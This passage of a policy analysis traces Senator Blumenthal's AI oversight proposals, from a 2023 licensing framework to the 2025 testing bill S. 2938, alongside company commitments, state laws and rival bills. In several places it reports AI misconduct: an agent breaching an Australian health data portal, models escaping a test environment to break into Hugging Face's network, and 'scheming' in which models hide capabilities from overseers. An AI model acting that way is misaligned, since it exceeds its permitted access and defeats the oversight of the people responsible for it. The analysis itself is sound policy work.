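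He concluded that the public could not rely on the companies alone, because their incentives pushed employees to get to market as soon as possible. He wanted standards, enforcement and a test of whether an AI system is "safe and effective", as the FDA requires of new drugs. He accepted Toner's phrase "light touch" as the goal but admitted that people would disagree about what it meant.

The testimony is good evidence about incentives, because people from three companies described similar pressures, but weaker evidence about how often those pressures led to an unsafe release. All four witnesses were critics, and nobody was there to answer for the companies. When Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 description of OpenAI's safety testing and asked whether it was accurate, Toner said it was possible to describe the company's activities that way, but she had doubts about how much testing was enough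 and who decided. She also shared Amodei's doubt that anyone could yet measure AI risks well, and called the science "extremely immature".

### Did the companies keep their promises?

In a more systematic check, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

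The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its company scores average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority, which fits what the insiders had told Blumenthal.

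A company that scored zero could still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security measures from thieves. Earning a point also does not prove good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show how much of this the companies would have done without making any promises.

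The developers Blumenthal most wanted to license scored much better than average, which complicates his argument. Companies such as Palantir and Adobe, which few people would call frontier developers, lowered the average. But the study supports both of his criticisms. The promises were so unspecific that the researchers had to write their own criteria, and even then they disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. Nobody could enforce disclosure, so more than a year after most companies had signed, 11 of the 16 still had no public evidence showing that they were protecting their model weights.

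### Restraint and failure in 2026

The best recent evidence against Blumenthal's view is that OpenAI shelved a model without a federal licensing law forcing it to. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

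So a leading company will sometimes give up a launch and publish embarrassing information without a licensing regime. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and chose what to disclose, and its decision did not bind any competitor. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and its allies made a similar point to Senate leaders that September, welcoming voluntary transparency but asking for binding standards.

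The evidence for Blumenthal's case includes exactly the kind of incident he worried about in 2023. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that nobody told the Australian government until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the network of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hawley called the test "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions about it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

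A licence would not necessarily have prevented either breach. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a licence required only before deployment, as Microsoft's Brad Smith had proposed, might have come too late. A licence to develop models could have required a more secure test environment, but only if the regulator had foreseen the danger better than OpenAI did. In the Australian case, a licensing body might have looked at the agent's test results and approved it. That case better supports a duty to report, which would not have stopped the breach but, if it included notifying the people affected, could have let Australia learn of it months earlier.

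Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause supports the narrower point that a company can withdraw a promise it made on its own. Only Congress could repeal a federal law, and the law would also bind the company's competitors, which removes one of the main reasons for abandoning a burdensome precaution.

### What states now require

State laws have filled part of the gap Blumenthal described. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which is part of what Saunders and Mitchell asked for. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

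Outside checking is coming more slowly. LaCasse reports that a new California law, SB 813, sets a January 2028 date for a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and that another sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

These laws weaken the claim that AI companies have no duty to report incidents and nowhere to report them. It is still debatable which incidents count as critical, and a breach with minor direct effects, like the one in Australia, might not qualify. The laws are also less strict than Blumenthal's licence, since a developer can report an incident on time and keep selling the model.

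### Voluntary review in Washington

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary version of the check that Blumenthal wanted to make compulsory. Executive Order 14409 lets the government review frontier models before release if their developers agree. The White House outlined the process to a few companies in August 2026 but had not published the details by mid-September. More than two dozen advocates asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

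The administration had also used compulsory powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to switch both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

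In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that such decisions were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" and could drive customers to Chinese models. They asked what standard the government applied, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal, and they wanted Congress to put the review process into law. Blumenthal did not sign it. The copy published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists Kirsten Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly.

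The June order shows that the government can already force a model off the market, at least for a while, without a licensing law. Licensing therefore looks less necessary as a source of that power, while a statute looks more useful as a limit on it, provided it says when officials may block a model and how a company can challenge them. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework doesn't specify either.

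## The 2025 bill: mandatory federal testing in place of a licence

On 29 September 2025 Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), with Blumenthal as his only co-sponsor. The bill put into legal language what a developer must do before releasing a powerful model, but it required much less than a licence. Developers would have to enter their largest models in a federal testing programme, and nobody would have the power to reject a model.

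### What developers would have to do

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an AI system counts as "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros. This definition is easier to apply than the framework's "sophisticated", because a company can work out before training whether the law will cover its model. But the threshold is so high that the bill would probably not cover GPT-4, the senators' own example in 2023 of a model that needed a licence. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about a fifth of the threshold. Most facial recognition software would also fall below the threshold.

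Better algorithms would also make the threshold out of date, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution of approval. Yoshua Bengio had wanted an agency in 2023 because legislators cannot keep up with AI, yet the bill leaves one of its most technical decisions to them.

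The Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would try to get past a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected from real attackers, and outsiders would assess the model independently where feasible. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its design and training. The framework had not mentioned weights. Testers with the weights can retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests, then find out what it can do. This is much harder through the chat window that customers use.

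A developer that refused to take part in the testing, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Releasing a model includes selling it, giving outsiders access to it and publishing it for anyone to download. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which Google or Microsoft could afford, but the bill sets no maximum.

The testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also covers serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

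Loss of control is defined so broadly that it includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French would technically qualify. Laboratory tests are poorly suited to measuring effects on the labour market. A tester can try to provoke a model into resisting shutdown, but cannot use the same method to find out how the model will affect wages.

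### Whether a model can fail

Commentators interpreted the ban on deployment differently. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria, and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". In its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, instead described a duty to disclose information before deployment.

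The bill's wording supports MIRI. A developer may deploy its model as long as it is taking part in the programme and has supplied what the Secretary requested. The bill sets no pass mark, the report goes to the developer, and any measures for containing the model are only recommendations. A company could learn from the report that its model is dangerous and still lawfully release it, whereas a licence at least implies that somebody can refuse it.

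The Secretary might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing the tests, so the department could argue that a company has not participated until the testers are done. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a chemical security blog, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation, and noted that nothing in it forbids the department to regulate. But a federal agency needs authority from Congress to ban a product, so the lack of a prohibition is not enough. If the department blocked a model because of bad test results, the company would have a strong case in court.

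MIRI regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it internally. The Secretary could arguably still ask a company for information before training begins, because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has taken steps to start a training run. The ban applies only when a model leaves the company's custody, so it would not have applied to the internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

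The bill leaves licensing for Congress to consider later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. Read literally, the clause requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, and it lists a new agency among the changes the plan might suggest. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might rewrite itself to escape their control. These options could include nationalisation. Congress could ignore all of these proposals, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

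### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | A new oversight body that grants licences | An Energy Department programme that tests but cannot refuse |
| Trigger | General-purpose models like GPT-4, or high-risk uses | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training |
| Condition for release | A licence, which requires four safety programmes | Taking part and supplying material on request |
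| Disclosure | To users, researchers and a public database | To the department, with reports to developers and Congress |
| Liability | Public enforcement and private lawsuits for harm | Fines for not complying, with no new right to sue |
| Independence from the president | Promised, though the legal form was unsettled | None, since the president can dismiss the Secretary |

The loss of independence matters most if a president wants a particular model released or company punished, because the president could fire a Secretary who disagreed. In other respects the Energy Department is a sensible choice. It runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of keeping nuclear secrets, which would be useful to an office holding the weights of every leading American model.

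Blumenthal had worried about weapons and loss of control since 2023, but as part of a long list of risks that included fraud, discrimination and deepfakes. They are the main concerns of the bill he co-sponsored in 2025. Yet in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, he promised scrutiny of "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties" and mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control.

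Much of the rest of the framework went into separate bills. In July 2025 he and Hawley introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue AI companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. Blumenthal said that big technology companies were "robbing America blind", according to Inside Investigator. The framework had already called for personal data protections and private lawsuits, but it had not addressed copyright.

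The GUARD Act likewise proposed specific rules where the framework had called for undefined "strict limits" on AI for children. WSHU's *Blumenthal introduces a bill to ban AI companions for kids* (2025) lists Hawley, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy as the other sponsors. The bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require companions to tell every user that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or encourages them to commit suicide.

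The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously. At the vote, Senator Blumenthal said the bill had grown out of his work with Hawley since 2023 and that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. The testing bill reflects the same distrust but had no comparable success, perhaps because bereaved parents had told senators in person about the harm from chatbots, whereas the worst harms the testing bill covers have not happened yet.

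### Why the licence went

Blumenthal's statement at the launch did not explain why he had set the licence aside. He said AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", which is at least as good a reason for a licence as for a test. The bill's stated purpose comes closer to an explanation, and anything beyond it is inference. Congress would first collect data from testing and then base its regulation on the results, which is a reasonable response to Dario Amodei's 2023 warning that the tests were not ready.

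Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, so Blumenthal no longer chaired the subcommittee, and his bills had a better chance with a Republican lead sponsor. That explains why Hawley's name comes first, but not why the bill's content is weaker, since Hawley had endorsed the licence two years earlier.

The president's opposition explains more of the shift from licensing to testing. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, but by the time CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government was opposing states that tried to regulate them. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration put innovation ahead of safety rules. A new independent regulator had little chance in that Congress, and a temporary programme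 in an existing department was easier to defend to Republicans.

The bill probably covers scheming and superintelligence, which the framework had not mentioned, because models had become more capable. The senators most likely dropped the licence for political reasons, since more dangerous models would be a reason to keep the power to refuse a release.

### State laws

The bill has no clause overriding state AI laws, and Blumenthal's record suggests that he wants to keep them. The framework had proposed that state attorneys general help enforce federal rules. In the summer of 2025, Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to *‘ONE RULE’*, a news report on a later attempt to block such laws. Blumenthal voted with the majority.

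That December, Trump signed an executive order against what the White House called a "patchwork" of state rules (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). LegisLetter's *S. 4216* lists five co-sponsors of a 2026 bill to cancel the order, including Connecticut's other senator, Murphy, but not Blumenthal. Senators don't co-sponsor many of the bills they would vote for, so his absence from the list is little evidence of his view.

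Blumenthal has a practical reason to protect state laws. The 2025 bill defines an adverse incident but doesn't require anyone to report one. If Congress passed it and overrode the state laws that do require reports, it would reopen the reporting gap he complained about in 2023.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters valued the bill mostly as a first step. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "a welcome show of bipartisan support". MIRI hoped that mandatory testing would give the government expertise and set a precedent for imposing burdens on AI developers. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to cover international agreements, because superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous.

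Daniel Ho of Stanford had warned that testing before release "is not enough" and that governments also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Biometric Update applied his warning to the bill and found that annual updates to Congress only partly met that need. The lack of fuller reporting is a serious weakness, because AI agents can behave differently once they have real tools and real targets, and the bill would give the department no regular way to learn when they do.

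Coyle objected that the bill provides no new money. Blumenthal was now proposing the kind of under-resourced body he had warned about in 2023. The department would have to take staff and computers from other work. With too few of either, it would write thin reports or, if it insisted on finishing its tests, cause long delays.

Coyle also worried that nothing would stop the department from sharing what developers gave it, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That law exempts trade secrets and classified material, so an ordinary request would probably not release a model's weights. The public might instead learn too little. Blumenthal said the programme would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit" from AI, but the tests would be classified and the bill has no equivalent of the framework's public database.

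### The push for a vote

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, favoured a "light" approach. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* reported that he had introduced a bill to let AI companies seek ten-year waivers from federal regulations. Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a co-sponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered there, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

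In September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They said recent attacks by AI agents on public websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the letter came within a week of public warnings by current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI about the risk the companies' products posed to humanity.

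House Speaker Mike Johnson thought those fears were overstated. He said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His objection to a moratorium does not apply well to this bill, which would not stop anyone from developing AI and would let every participating company release its models. A long queue for testing could still slow American companies.

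Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had great power over AI companies, and the June order to Anthropic had shown that it did. Hawley answered this best when he said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward." Without a law, a future president could end the informal testing at any time.

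On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The next day, at a hearing chaired by Hawley, Blumenthal urged senators to support the testing bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, which would go further than the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had also asked for more than the bill in their September letter, which called for binding standards and for states to keep the right to add their own.

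### The bill and its rivals in December 2026

The bill was referred to committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists nothing after that. By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other lawmakers had meanwhile proposed stronger measures. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December there were three serious proposals to give the government that power without overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and does not count Blumenthal's bill among them.

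Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as S. 2938, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a House Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time given how fast the models are improving.

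Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, comes closest to the licence Blumenthal asked for in 2023. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas S. 2938 would only require it to take part in testing. But independent organisations would check the models, and Blumenthal had preferred testing by a public body. All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary the president can dismiss, so none would create the independent agency the framework called for.

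Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House had by then told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In practice, the administration had moved closer to Blumenthal's position than the president's September posts suggested. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set rules for AI quickly.
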